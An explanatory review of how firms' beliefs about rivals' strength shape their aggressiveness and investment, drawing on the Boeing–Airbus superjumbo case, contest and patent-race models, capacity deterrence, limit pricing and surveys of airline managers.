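# How beliefs about rivals' capabilities shape firm aggressiveness and investment

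## What the question is and why it is hard to answer

Firms decide how hard to compete and how much to invest partly on the basis of what they think their rivals can do. The central question is whether a firm that believes its rival is strong competes harder as a result or holds back. Economists and researchers in strategy and organisational behaviour have studied how these beliefs affect firms' prices, products, factories and research and development (R&D). The same question now arises for the companies developing advanced artificial intelligence. A firm's "belief" here means the estimate its managers act on, which may be incomplete or wrong.

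### Boeing, Airbus and the superjumbo

The market for very large airliners in the 1990s is an example. Boeing's 747 seated about 420 passengers and had no competitor of its size. The largest aircraft from Airbus, its European rival, seated about 330. According to strategy+business' *Game Theory*, an article from about 1998, Boeing made $45 million on each 747 it sold for $150 million. The two companies formed a joint team in 1993 to study a still larger aircraft, because developing one from scratch would cost a projected $15 billion and the market looked too small for two. Airbus came to suspect that Boeing was using the joint work to delay any competitor to the 747. In 1995 Airbus went ahead alone with a 550-seat design, the A3XX, at an estimated cost of about $8 billion.

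Boeing responded by announcing a stretched 747 for 600 passengers, which it said it could develop for $2 billion. Airbus therefore had to decide whether to commit $8 billion without knowing whether Boeing could produce a competing aircraft for a quarter of that sum. If Boeing could, it could also undercut Airbus's A3XX on price. *Boeing and Airbus* (Al-Najjar, Aoyagi and colleagues, 2006), a business-school case on the decision, treats Boeing's development cost as the key strategic uncertainty, particularly how much its experience with the 747 would reduce the cost of a new aircraft.

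British Airways and Singapore Airlines, the carriers that most wanted bigger aircraft, considered the 747's technology outdated, and Boeing raised its estimate from $2 billion to $5 billion and then to $7 billion. In January 1997 it stopped work on the larger 747s because of a lack of orders, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Will Stop Work on 'Superjumbos'*. Much the same choice had returned by 1999, when the A3XX had become a $10 billion project and Boeing was again considering a stretched 747, according to *Airbus and Boeing* (Bodily and Lichtendahl, 2008). Boeing gave up that version too, in March 2001. By then Airbus had 66 orders for its aircraft, now called the A380, and Boeing had found no buyers, according to *Boeing drops super-jumbo* (Isidore, 2001).

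### Capability, belief, intention and competition

Boeing's actual capability was what it could build, at what cost and by what date. Airbus had to form its belief about that capability from Boeing's announcements, airlines' reactions and its own knowledge of the industry, and its estimate could be too high or too low. Boeing may not have known the true figure either, since its published number more than tripled.

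Airbus also needed to judge what Boeing intended. A firm may be able to develop a product but not want to, and Boeing had a reason for reluctance because each superjumbo it sold might replace a sale of the 747, which already earned it a large profit. Economists call this the replacement effect. Chris Mecray, an aerospace analyst, told Isidore in 2001 that Boeing "never offered a real program" and that airlines had realized this. Mecray was judging Boeing's commitment, and he could still have thought highly of its engineers. The distinction between ability and intent matters for research because a manager who rates a rival as "threatening" may mean that it is capable, hostile, or both.

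The intensity of competition also differs from a firm's beliefs about a rival, because it is a property of the market. It depends on factors such as the number of sellers and how easily customers can switch between them. By the late 1990s, only Boeing and Airbus still made large airliners, and both doubted that the market could support two superjumbos. Those conditions would have been the same whether Airbus estimated Boeing's development cost at $2 billion or $7 billion. A finding that firms in crowded markets invest more would not show that they do so because they think highly of any particular rival.

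A firm's beliefs about a rival's capability and intentions also change as the rival acts. The main point of the case by Al-Najjar and colleagues is that Boeing's moves would signal what it privately knew about its costs. Boeing had reason to act differently if it could develop the aircraft at low cost than if it could not, so Airbus could infer something about Boeing's costs from its moves. They argue that this removed any advantage Boeing might have gained by moving first.

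### Aggressiveness and investment

Andrevski and Ferrier (2016), in *Does It Pay to Compete Aggressively?*, define competitive aggressiveness as how many competitive actions a firm carries out and how often. These actions include price cuts, new products, marketing campaigns and entries into new markets. In a broader sense, aggressiveness also covers how varied the actions are and how readily the firm responds to rivals' actions.

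Investment is spending now for later advantage. Economists often use the word only for new plant, machinery and equipment, as the Reserve Bank of Fiji does in its explanation of the term. For firms that compete through technology, R&D should also count as investment, and for AI companies, so should computing power.

Aggressiveness and investment often rise together, since a firm cannot launch a product that it has not developed. But they can also move in opposite directions, because a firm under pressure may cut its research budget to pay for lower prices. Lockheed made a similar choice around 1969, when it was selling the L-1011, a wide-body airliner with Rolls-Royce engines. *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market* (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001) recounts that several airlines preferred American engines. Lockheed considered offering one as an option, estimated the extra cost at more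 than $100 million, put the plan off indefinitely and competed harder on price instead. Whether Lockheed appeared more aggressive or seemed to be holding back therefore depended on whether an observer tracked its prices or its product development.

Boeing's stretched 747 is another case in which aggressiveness and investment differed. Announcing the aircraft was a competitive move, but it committed Boeing to very little spending, and Mecray contrasted it with the $1 billion that Airbus had already put into the A380. Andrevski and Ferrier argue that a firm's costs rise steeply as it shortens the time between its moves, because it wastes resources, makes more mistakes and has less time to learn. A firm that acts very often may therefore have less money left for projects that pay off years later. For these reasons, evidence about how beliefs affect aggressiveness can't be assumed to apply to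 investment, or the reverse.

### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that a firm will compete harder against a strong rival. It has customers and profits to lose, and if the two are closely matched, a little more effort may decide the outcome. The firm may also invest early, to take a position before the rival can or to persuade the rival not to try, which economists call pre-emption. By the same reasoning, a firm that thinks its rival is weak will put in less effort.

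In 1968, Lockheed's L-1011 was competing with a close substitute, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. McDonnell Douglas won the first order, but Lockheed won the next three large ones. Lockheed then declined a proposal to supply the L-1011 with the General Electric engine that United Airlines preferred. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that Lockheed may have declined because it sensed that it had already won. United ordered the DC-10 in April, which kept McDonnell Douglas in the market, and both manufacturers eventually made huge losses.

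The opposite prediction, called the discouragement effect, is that a strong rival deters effort. If the rival will probably win whatever the firm does, extra spending improves the firm's chances only slightly, and the money is better spent elsewhere. In 2001 Boeing conceded the largest class of airliner to Airbus and turned to a smaller, faster design, which at least resembles this effect. On this account, a firm is more likely to attack a weak rival, because a moderate extra effort may drive it out.

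The two predictions can both be right. In contest models, where each side's chance of winning rises with its own effort and falls with its rival's, a firm may respond in either way depending on how far apart the two sides are. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when each prediction holds, given conditions such as how large the rival's lead seems, how much the prize is worth and whether the firm can invest elsewhere.

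### Why observed behaviour does not settle the matter

Firms rarely write down what they think of their rivals in a form that researchers can use. Company accounts show spending and the trade press covers prices and launches, but neither records the estimates of rivals that led to those decisions. Researchers often measure a rival's actual strength instead, for example by its size or its patents, and assume that managers saw it accurately. This is a large assumption, given that systematic evidence remains limited even on whether firms know the available facts about their competitors' main decisions (Kim, 2025, *The Value of Competitor Information*).

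Public statements are doubtful evidence of what a firm believes about its rivals, because the firm may make them to influence those rivals. When Boeing cancelled its superjumbo project in 1997, John Hayhurst, who ran it, blamed weak demand. The magazine strategy+business suggested that the announcement might have been a last attempt to talk Airbus out of the market, but Hayhurst may equally have meant what he said. He forecast demand for fewer than 500 aircraft between 1997 and 2014, while Airbus was predicting sales of 1,400. A firm with Boeing's forecast might well have withdrawn even if it thought its rival was weak, so we can infer little from the withdrawal alone about what Boeing thought of Airbus.

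A second difficulty is that common shocks can make several firms move together even when they aren't responding to one another. The aviation industry was in crisis in the early 1970s. Airlines cancelled many orders, and Boeing cut its workforce from 105,000 in 1968 to 38,000 in 1971. Orders for Lockheed's L-1011 also fell, although Cabral and Kretschmer think doubts about the survival of Rolls-Royce probably contributed. Someone with only the output figures could easily mistake a slump for manufacturers reacting to one another. Other shocks move firms in opposite directions. After a DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974, several airlines tried to get rid of the aircraft and its competitors gained. In the output figures, this would look like one firm pulling back in response to another.

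Manski (2006) describes two hypotheses for why people in the same group behave alike. Each person may be influenced by how common the behaviour is in the group, which he calls an endogenous effect, or they may face similar environments, which he calls a correlated effect. In drug research, for instance, a scientific discovery can lead every company to spend more on the same disease at once. In *Racing to Invest?*, an analysis of research spending at 10 large pharmaceutical firms, Cockburn and Henderson therefore account for common responses to outside events before they look for signs of racing.

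Causation also runs in both directions. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus accelerated the A3XX in late 1996, drawing away the interest of almost every major airline that Boeing had hoped to sign up first. Airbus was thus partly responsible for the shortage of orders that Boeing gave as its reason for stopping, and Airbus presumably hurried partly because of Boeing's plans. Manski (1993) named this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A researcher who observes only how people behave cannot infer whether a group's average behaviour influences its members without already knowing who belongs to which group, and even then the inference may fail. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009) explain that in the standard linear model the problem remains even without correlated effects, because the members' behaviour is determined simultaneously.

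A small calculation gives an idea of how far the raw figures can mislead. Suppose that two similar firms, A and B, each adjust their investment to the other's:

- A's investment = b × B's investment + other influences on A
- B's investment = b × A's investment + other influences on B

All quantities are departures from their normal level. The number b, which lies between −1 and 1, is what the researcher wants to know. It is positive if a rival's spending provokes more spending and negative if it deters it. Let r be the correlation between the other influences on A and those on B, which common shocks will raise, and let these influences vary equally for both firms. A researcher who fits a straight line to A's investment against B's will then obtain, in place of b, a slope of

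(2b + r(1 + b²)) / (1 + b² + 2br).

If b is 0.3 and there are no common shocks, the slope is about 0.55, nearly twice the true response, because it combines A's effect on B with B's effect on A. If b is −0.3 and r is 0.7, the slope is about +0.24, so the firms appear to provoke each other when they actually deter each other. More observations of the same kind would make the estimate of the slope more precise but no closer to b. The equations also leave out beliefs about capability, so even a correct value of b would describe only how firms respond to spending.

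### What each kind of evidence can contribute

In a formal model, a researcher can change a firm's belief about its rival while holding everything else constant, and so work out which assumptions make the firm fight and which make it yield, but the model cannot show which of those assumptions hold for real firms.

Surveys come closest to measuring beliefs directly. *Competitive tension* (2007), for example, uses assessments of competitors by managers and other people in the industry. It studies the strain between a firm and a particular rival that is likely to lead the firm to act against that rival. It draws on the awareness-motivation-capability framework, in which a firm acts only if it notices the rival, has reason to act and is able to. A weakness of surveys is that managers may call a rival strong because they are already fighting it.

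Records of competitive moves show what many firms did over long periods, but researchers usually have to infer what the firms believed. Andrevski and Ferrier's work, for example, covers 141 firms in three technology industries from 1995 to 2006. Investment data capture commitments that are expensive to reverse and therefore harder to fake than an announcement. But these data are also very exposed to common shocks, and Cockburn and Henderson caution that theory can explain a wide variety of behaviour as the outcome of strategic interaction, so it is difficult to rule strategy out from any pattern of spending.

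Experiments address common shocks and two-way causation most directly, because the researcher randomly chooses which firms learn something about their rivals. Kim did this with competitors' prices across 3,218 personal care businesses. But a rival's prices are much easier to look up than its capabilities. Laboratory experiments can control what participants believe about an opponent's strength, but the participants usually play for small sums and do not run companies.

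## Economic models of responding to a strong or weak rival

### A contest for one prize

Economists often start from a contest in which two firms compete for a single prize worth V, such as a patent. Firm 1 chooses effort x₁, firm 2 chooses x₂, and firm 1 wins with probability x₁ / (x₁ + x₂), so equal efforts give each firm an even chance. Each unit of effort costs c₁ for firm 1 and c₂ for firm 2. A more capable firm has a lower unit cost because it makes more progress with the same money.

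Firm 1 adds effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what it costs, which happens when V x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁. Firm 2 faces the same condition with the numbers swapped. The two conditions together give

x₁ = V c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)².

The table shows the outcome when firm 1's cost is 1 and both firms know each other's costs.

| Firm 2's cost | Firm 1's effort | Firm 2's effort | Firm 1's chance of winning |
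|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (three times weaker) | 0.1875V | 0.0625V | 75% |
| 1 (equal) | 0.25V | 0.25V | 50% |
| 1/3 (three times stronger) | 0.1875V | 0.5625V | 25% |

Firm 1 works hardest against an equal, and it eases off by the same amount against the weaker rival as against the stronger one.

A rival's spending has a separate effect from its capability. Firm 1's best reply to a given x₂ is √(V x₂) − x₂, which rises until x₂ reaches 0.25V and then falls. Firm 1 should therefore increase its effort when a weak rival does, but reduce it when a strong rival increases its own. The two firms spend equal amounts in every row of the table because the stronger firm gets more effort for each dollar, so comparing their budgets would not show which was ahead.

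### When the firm is wrong about its rival

Suppose the firms are equal, each with a cost of 1, but firm 1 wrongly thinks firm 2's cost is 3. Firm 2 knows the truth and assumes firm 1 does too. Firm 1 spends 0.1875V and expects a 75% chance of winning, while firm 2 spends 0.25V. Firm 1's real chance is 0.1875 / 0.4375, or 43%, compared with 50% if it knew firm 2's true cost. Its mistake also reduces total effort from 0.5V to 0.4375V.

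The mistake reduces firm 1's expected profit only slightly, from 0.25V to about 0.24V, because the money it saves on effort nearly makes up for the lower chance of winning. Firm 2's expected profit rises from 0.25V to 0.32V. If both firms underrate each other in this way, each spends 0.1875V, still wins half the time and makes about 0.31V, so both do better than if they had known the truth. A firm could hold such a belief for a long time without finding any reason in its accounts to change it.

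Firm 1 would also spend 0.1875V if it wrongly thought firm 2 was three times stronger. An observer who knew the firms were equal and saw one spending too little couldn't tell whether it was complacent or discouraged.

A firm may also be unsure which of these rivals it faces. Treating the rival as an equal as a compromise would then be a poor rule, because the firm would spend 0.25V when 0.1875V is best against either. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyses a somewhat different contest, in which each side knows only its own cost. Expected effort in that contest depends on both the average of the possible costs and how widely they vary.

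### Does a mismatch lower total effort?

Much of the literature applies the term "discouragement effect" to the combined effort of both sides, but the theory is less settled about combined effort. In the contest above, combined effort is V / (c₁ + c₂). This is 0.5V when the firms are equally strong and 0.75V when firm 2 is three times stronger, so a stronger rival lowers firm 1's effort but raises the total.

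Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the discouragement effect on total effort has no robust basis in models where firms choose once. Much depends on how the modeller makes the two sides unequal. If their costs move from 1 and 1 to 0.75 and 1.25, total effort stays at 0.5V, but if their abilities (1 divided by cost) change by the same amounts, total effort falls to about 0.47V. Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example of a tournament in which total effort rises as the sides become less equal. In models where only relative ability matters, they find that the stronger and weaker sides' efforts normally move in opposite directions as a gap opens, and that the familiar result in which both reduce their effort is a special case.

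Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, disagrees at least in part. He finds that disparity between rivals discourages effort in a large family of contests where luck affects the outcome, including the usual tournament and a standard foundation for the contest above. The laboratory evidence also doesn't match the symmetrical pattern in the table. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) found that people cut their effort against stronger opponents but not against weaker ones.

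A firm's own best response matters more to its spending decision than total spending does. The hump-shaped response in the table follows from one particular formula for the chance of winning and is not a general law.

### Races in which firms watch each other's progress

Research takes years, and a firm can change course as it learns how much progress its rival has made. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that falls behind should give up. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience. Both firms gain experience at the same speed, so whichever started first stays ahead. The research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two firms that both continued until the discovery.

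Under these assumptions, the follower never starts, however small the gap. Each firm loses money at first and would expect to break even only after gaining enough experience. The leader reaches that point sooner and will then stay in the race whatever the follower does. The follower, which would still expect a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower stays out, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

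The result depends on the follower having no way to overtake the leader. If the research has two stages, a follower may get lucky, finish the first stage before the leader and become the favourite. That chance may make it worth competing for a while, although the follower will still drop out at the start for some values of the costs and the prize.

Overtaking can also be possible when firms learn of their rivals' moves after a delay. In another of their models, a firm chooses in each period whether to stop, take one step or take two steps, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. When the firms are level and near enough to the finish, both take two steps. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

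When the leader is one step ahead, both firms have to be unpredictable. The follower would sprint and draw level if the leader always went slowly, and would quit if the leader always went fast, in which case the leader could have saved money by slowing down. Suppose that the patent is worth 10, a slow period costs 0.4 and a fast one costs 1, and that the leader is one step from the finish and the follower two. The leader then goes fast with probability 0.8, and the follower has a 0.12 probability of trying to catch up. A larger prize makes the leader more likely to go fast and lets a follower one step behind stay in the race when it is further from the finish, but it does not help a follower two steps behind. As the delay in information shrinks towards zero, the follower always drops out.

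Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached different conclusions about races with and without uncertain technological progress. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), which has no such uncertainty, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize and how patient, efficient and close to the finish it is. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows.

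Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race where firms can vary their spending continuously. The leader always spends more than the follower, and both increase their spending if the follower catches up. When one firm pulls ahead, either may spend more or less in theory, but in the simulations the firm that fell behind never spent more. It was most likely to quit if the fixed costs of staying in were high, the prize was small or it heavily discounted future earnings.

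In Grossman and Shapiro's race, a firm works harder when its rival is faster. Its effort depends on how much a breakthrough would improve its position, and a faster rival makes its current position worth less, so it gains more from a breakthrough. In the one-off contest, by contrast, a firm facing a strong rival cuts back when that rival does more. Much of the difference arises because firms in the race pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, while firms in the contest commit their effort at the outset.

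Grossman and Shapiro assume that each firm knows immediately whether its rival has completed the first stage. They acknowledge that delays would be more realistic, but firms would then have to keep revising their beliefs, which would make the analysis much harder. Firms can act only on the gap they believe exists, so in the race with delayed information, a firm that was level with its rival but wrongly thought it was two steps behind would drop out despite having an even chance of winning.

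### Firms that lag behind

Philippe Aghion and co-authors developed a model of step-by-step innovation (2001, 2005) in which a firm that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake. The two firms in an industry are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and level firms earn 4 each when competition is mild and 1 each when it is fierce. Fiercer competition raises the reward for moving ahead of a level rival from 6 to 9, but cuts the laggard's reward for catching up from 4 to 1.

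The effect of competition on an industry's innovation depends on how often its firms are level. When competition is mild, level firms have little reason to innovate and so tend to stay level, and more competition leads them to innovate more. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, so the typical industry has a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition intensifies, following an inverted U.

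Sacco and Schmutzler (2009), in *Is there a U-shaped relation between competition and investment?*, obtained the opposite curve from a simple model in which two firms first invest to lower production costs and then choose how much to sell. Competition becomes more intense as their products become more alike. With the numbers they chose, each of two equal firms invests 9.09 when the products are very different, 7.75 at an intermediate level and 8.29 when they are identical. Stronger competition reduces the profit on each sale, which discourages investment, but it also makes sales respond more to a cost advantage, which encourages it. The second effect outweighs the first once profit margins are thin.

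The effect is negative throughout for a firm well behind its rival. In the same example, a firm whose initial cost is 25 per unit, compared with its rival's 21, invests 7.75, then 5.75, then 3.71. It makes so little on each sale that it gains little from winning more customers.

Both models vary the intensity of competition, but Sacco and Schmutzler's figures can also show how a firm responds to a rival's strength. When the products are identical, a firm with a cost of 21 invests 8.29 against an equal and 11.71 against a rival with a cost of 25. By their formula, a firm with a cost of 25 would invest about 7.14 against an equal but only 3.71 against a rival with a cost of 21. Unlike the firms in the contest, these firms invest more the weaker their rival is, because a firm sells more against a weak rival and so gains more from lowering its cost per unit. An overconfident firm in this market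 would therefore invest too much, rather than too little as in the contest.

Sacco and Schmutzler find that when firms compete on price instead of quantity, the U shape holds only for strong leaders. They conclude that it makes more sense to ask which relationship arises in which circumstances than to look for one that always applies.

### Building capacity to keep a rival out

A firm may also invest to change its rival's plans, as well as respond to them. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could deter newcomers by holding spare capacity and threatening to use it if anyone entered. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the firm would want to carry it out after entry. Capacity can give it that incentive because the firm has already paid for it, so the cost of the factory no longer counts against producing more.

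A small example of Dixit's argument shows how the established firm's investment depends on its rival's strength. In the example, the market price is 100 minus total output. Each unit costs 10 to make and needs capacity costing 30, which the established firm buys in advance and cannot resell. The newcomer has the same costs plus a fixed cost of entry, so a low entry cost makes it a stronger rival.

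- If entry costs 300, the newcomer stays out anyway. The established firm builds capacity of 30, as it would with no rival at all.
- If entry costs 150, the newcomer would enter against capacity of 30 and make a profit of 75. The established firm builds about 36, at which the newcomer would lose money.
- If entry costs 50, deterrence would take capacity of about 46. The established firm would not want to use more than 40 after entry, so the threat is not believable. It builds 30 and shares the market.

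Investment is again highest against a rival of middling strength. In that case the established firm earns 864 by keeping the newcomer out, compared with 450 if it shares the market. It uses all its capacity, so an outside observer might not suspect that the firm built it with a rival in mind. A firm that overestimates a weak newcomer will build capacity it doesn't need, and one that mistakes a middling newcomer for an unstoppable one will give up a market it could have kept.

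### Low prices as a signal

A firm may also try to influence what a rival believes about the firm's own costs. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in 1982 using the old idea of limit pricing, in which an established firm keeps its price low to discourage entry. They argued that a newcomer doesn't know the established firm's costs and may take a low price as a sign of efficiency, so the price can deter entry even though the firm could charge more later.

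A low price signals that a firm is efficient only if an inefficient firm would not copy it. Suppose an inefficient firm would lose 50 by charging the low price and gain 40 by keeping a newcomer out. It would not charge that price, so a newcomer who sees it can conclude that the firm is efficient. If keeping the newcomer out were worth 60, an inefficient firm would copy the price, and an efficient firm would have to charge even less to distinguish itself.

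When prices reveal costs in this way, the newcomer enters in the same cases as it would have if it had known the costs all along, and the efficient firm has given up some profit just to avoid looking inefficient. In other versions, efficient and inefficient firms charge the same price, so the newcomer learns nothing from it and may make the wrong decision. The same logic gave Airbus a reason to doubt Boeing's $2 billion estimate for the stretched 747, since publishing it cost Boeing about the same whether or not it was true.

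### Disclosing or hiding research progress

Whether a firm discloses a discovery or keeps it secret may affect how long its rivals stay in the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither firm knows whether the first stage is feasible. A firm that solves it can either disclose the solution, which earns an immediate reward but lets the rival start on the second stage, or work on the second stage in secret.

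The firms in the model disclose early successes, hide later ones, and leave if they have had no success after a certain time. The reason lies in what each firm learns from the other's silence. While both would disclose a success, the belief that the first stage is feasible after time t without one is

α e^(−2Ht) / (α e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α),

where α is the initial belief and H is the rate at which each firm would succeed if the stage were feasible. Suppose that α is 0.5 and H is one success a year. After a year with no success from either firm, the belief falls from 50% to about 12%. The firm's own failure would have lowered it only to about 27%, so the rest of the pessimism comes from the rival's silence.

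This gives a firm that succeeds late a reason to say nothing, because its rival is already close to giving up and, hearing no news, may soon leave the race. A firm that succeeds early would have to wait much longer for its rival to leave, so it takes the immediate reward. Song and Zhao show that competition can even make the project less likely to succeed than if one firm worked on it alone, because fear of having fallen behind adds to doubt about feasibility and both firms leave too soon.

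The early-then-late pattern does not always hold. If a discovery becomes more valuable with further work, a firm may hide it at first and disclose it once it has matured. Song and Zhao also mention research on other reasons to disclose, such as signalling strength, persuading a cautious competitor to leave or preventing a rival from patenting the idea. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study races in which each firm's progress is secret and conclude that stronger patents don't necessarily lead to more openness.

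Secrecy can also change the kind of research rivals attempt. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues that competitors who can't see the best existing solution must either refine their own, which is usually worse, or attempt a large leap past a frontier whose position they don't know. Hiding a strong result may therefore push a rival towards riskier projects instead of discouraging the rival.

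### Private information and overinvestment

Firms can invest too much even when they interpret their information correctly. *Investment Efficiency and Product Market Competition* (Stoughton, Wong and Yi, 2016) models firms that each receive a private, imperfect signal about consumer demand and then decide how much to produce. A firm with an encouraging signal expects its rivals to have received similar ones, and it chooses its output with their likely response in mind. The firms invest more than they would if they had pooled their information.

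Rising costs are part of the explanation. If cost grows with the square of output, producing 8 units in one case and 12 in another costs more than producing 10 in both, so errors in either direction raise the average cost. Competition makes the problem worse because firms respond more strongly to their signals about demand but have less incentive to pay for accurate ones. The model shows that private information about demand can lead to overinvestment, but it assumes firms know how capable their rivals are, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty about a rival's capability would have the same effect.

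### Assumptions that change the answer

A capability gap reduces a firm's effort less when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner. To vary the role of luck, the model can set firm 1's chance of winning to x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r), where a higher r means that effort counts for more and luck for less. When r is 1, as above, a firm facing a rival three times as strong puts in 25% less effort than it would against an equal. When r is 0.5, it puts in only about 7% less. Giving the loser part of V as a consolation prize reduces both firms' effort whatever the other's strength, because they then compete only for the difference between what the winner and loser receive.

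In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) model two sides with unequal costs that compete on several fronts at once. When the prize depends only on how many fronts each side wins, the organiser gets the most effort from them by splitting the prize unless one side wins by a large enough margin. Giving the whole prize to whichever side wins a bare majority may therefore draw less effort than the two sides' abilities would allow.

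What firms can observe affects pre-emption and deterrence differently. In the race studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, slower news helps the follower, who can catch up before the leader reacts. But capacity deters a newcomer only if the newcomer knows about it, so secret investment has no deterrent effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the speed of news also matters when firms that share a risk of disaster are deciding whether to stop racing.

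Capacity can fail to deter entry if the established firm can resell it. In the capacity example with an entry cost of 150, suppose the firm could resell unused capacity for the 30 per unit it had paid. Keeping a unit in use would then cost it 40 again, including the resale value it gave up. After entry, it would sell capacity until it was producing only 20. The newcomer would foresee this, enter and make a profit of 250.

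An irreversible commitment is dangerous if a firm has misjudged its rival, so an uncertain firm has a reason to wait for better information. Pre-emption models leave this out when they assume that everyone knows the costs and the prize. Waiting is worth less if the rival may commit first, so believing that a rival is strong can make a firm both more cautious about investing and more anxious to invest soon.

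## Surveys of how managers see their rivals

Strategy researchers have asked managers which rivals they watch, which they take most seriously and what they expect those rivals to do next, whereas economists who build models assume a belief about a rival and work out what the firm should do. The managers' answers are evidence of what they believed, but much weaker evidence of how those beliefs affected what their firms did.

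### The awareness-motivation-capability framework

Much of this work uses the awareness-motivation-capability framework, in which a firm's response to a rival depends on whether it notices the rival, has a reason to act, and is able to act. A strong rival is hard to overlook, and the damage it could do gives the firm a reason to act. But the firm may doubt that it could win a fight or withstand retaliation. The framework is therefore compatible with both fighting harder and holding back, which makes it more useful as a list of what to measure than as a way to predict behavior.

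In *Competitor Analysis and Interfirm Rivalry* (1996), Ming-Jer Chen proposed two measures for comparing a firm with each of its competitors. Market commonality measures a competitor's presence in the markets that matter to the firm. Resource similarity measures how closely the competitor's resources match the firm's in type and amount.

For airlines, Chen calculated firm A's market commonality with firm B by adding up, over all routes,

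(A's passengers on the route / A's total passengers) × (B's passengers on the route / all passengers on the route).

Suppose airline A carries 80% of its passengers on one route, where airline B has half the traffic, and the two compete on no other route. A's market commonality with B is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If that route accounts for only 10% of B's passengers and A has 40% of its traffic, B's market commonality with A is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. A has good reason to watch B closely, while B may hardly think about A. Chen called this competitive asymmetry. Because of it, researchers can't assume that two firms see each other as equally threatening.

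A rival with similar resources can look more threatening because it can do what the firm does. An airline with the same kinds of aircraft can fly the same routes at a similar cost, copy a new service quickly and answer a price cut with one of its own. A rival with different resources may have to respond differently. Oregon State University's *Competitor Analysis Framework*, a textbook chapter, describes how Starbucks came under pressure in China from the low prices of Luckin Coffee, a fast-growing local chain. Starbucks tried to avoid a price war and responded with all-day dining and bakery cafés.

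Chen predicted that a firm would be less likely to attack a rival with similar resources or many shared markets, because that rival could retaliate effectively and in places where this would harm the firm. If such a rival attacked first, though, the firm would be more likely to respond. On this view, a firm that believes its rival is strong attacks less often but responds to attacks more often, so counting all its competitive moves together could hide the effect.

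### Competitive tension among airlines

Chen later worked with Kuo-Hsien Su and Wenpin Tsai on *Competitive tension*, which measures how much strain managers and others in the airline industry perceived between particular pairs of carriers. The study explains these perceptions by three features of the rival:

- its scale relative to the firm's
- the number of attacks it makes
- its capability to contest, meaning its ability to fight back

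All three features influenced perceived tension separately, and the importance of one also depended on another. For example, frequent attacks might worry an airline more if the rival making them is also large.

Of these findings, the effect of a rival's capability to contest bears most directly on how firms respond to strong rivals. It supports the idea that managers consider a rival's strength when they decide which competitors matter. The effect of attacks suggests that earlier fighting partly shapes how managers see a rival, which makes it hard to tell whether tension leads to conflict or follows from it.

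Surveys that ask managers to rank their rivals can show which ones managers consider more important, but not whether managers feel threatened overall. Suppose each manager ranks five rivals, with the first getting 5 points and the last getting 1. Every complete ranking adds up to 15 points, so a manager who finds all the rivals alarming gives the same total as one who finds them all harmless.

Counting pairs of firms can also make a small survey look large. Ten airlines, for example, would form 90 pairs if each airline's view of another counted separately. If only 20 people judged those pairs, one person's unusual opinions could affect several pairs at once.

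Airlines suit this kind of research because there are few of them, they compete on publicly known routes, and the US government publishes their traffic figures. For the same reasons, airline managers probably judge their competitors more accurately than managers do in industries where firms develop products in secret. A study of airlines can show that a rival's strength sometimes affects how managers see it, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in other industries.

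Yasar and Gerede (2020) found a partly different result in another airline market, domestic routes in Turkey. Perceived tension was higher where two airlines shared more of their markets, but resource similarity and competitive asymmetry had no significant effect. The argument about similar resources therefore has less support than the one about shared markets, although a small national market may contain too few airlines for a study to detect a moderate effect.

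Yasar and Gerede also found less tension in more concentrated markets, where a few carriers handled most of the traffic. An airline's view of a rival may therefore depend on market structure as well as on the rival's capabilities.

### Knowing a rival's priorities

Managers may also have beliefs about how a rival sees its own competitors. Tsai, Su and Chen (2011), in *Seeing Through the Eyes of a Rival*, call the accuracy of these beliefs "competitor acumen". They asked top managers at major US airlines to rank their competitors, and then to predict how those competitors would rank their own. They compared each airline's predictions with the rival's actual ranking to measure how well the airline understood the rival's priorities.

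Airlines with more accurate guesses tended to gain market share relative to the rival. According to *Gaining a competitive advantage within your market* (2010), Pennsylvania State University's summary of the research, this is because a firm that knows whom its rival fears can choose where to attack. It can cut prices in a market where the rival is preoccupied with another competitor, with less risk of a counterattack.

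Suppose airline B is most worried about C and pays little attention to A. If A's managers wrongly think they are B's main concern, they will expect retaliation that may never come. They might stay out of a profitable route even though they have judged B's strength correctly. Misjudging a rival's attention can therefore make a firm hold back, much as misjudging the rival's capability can.

Tsai and colleagues argue that firms develop this understanding in two ways. A firm learns about a rival first-hand when they meet in the same markets. It can also imagine a rival's situation when both compete with the same companies in several markets, because it faces many of the same pressures.

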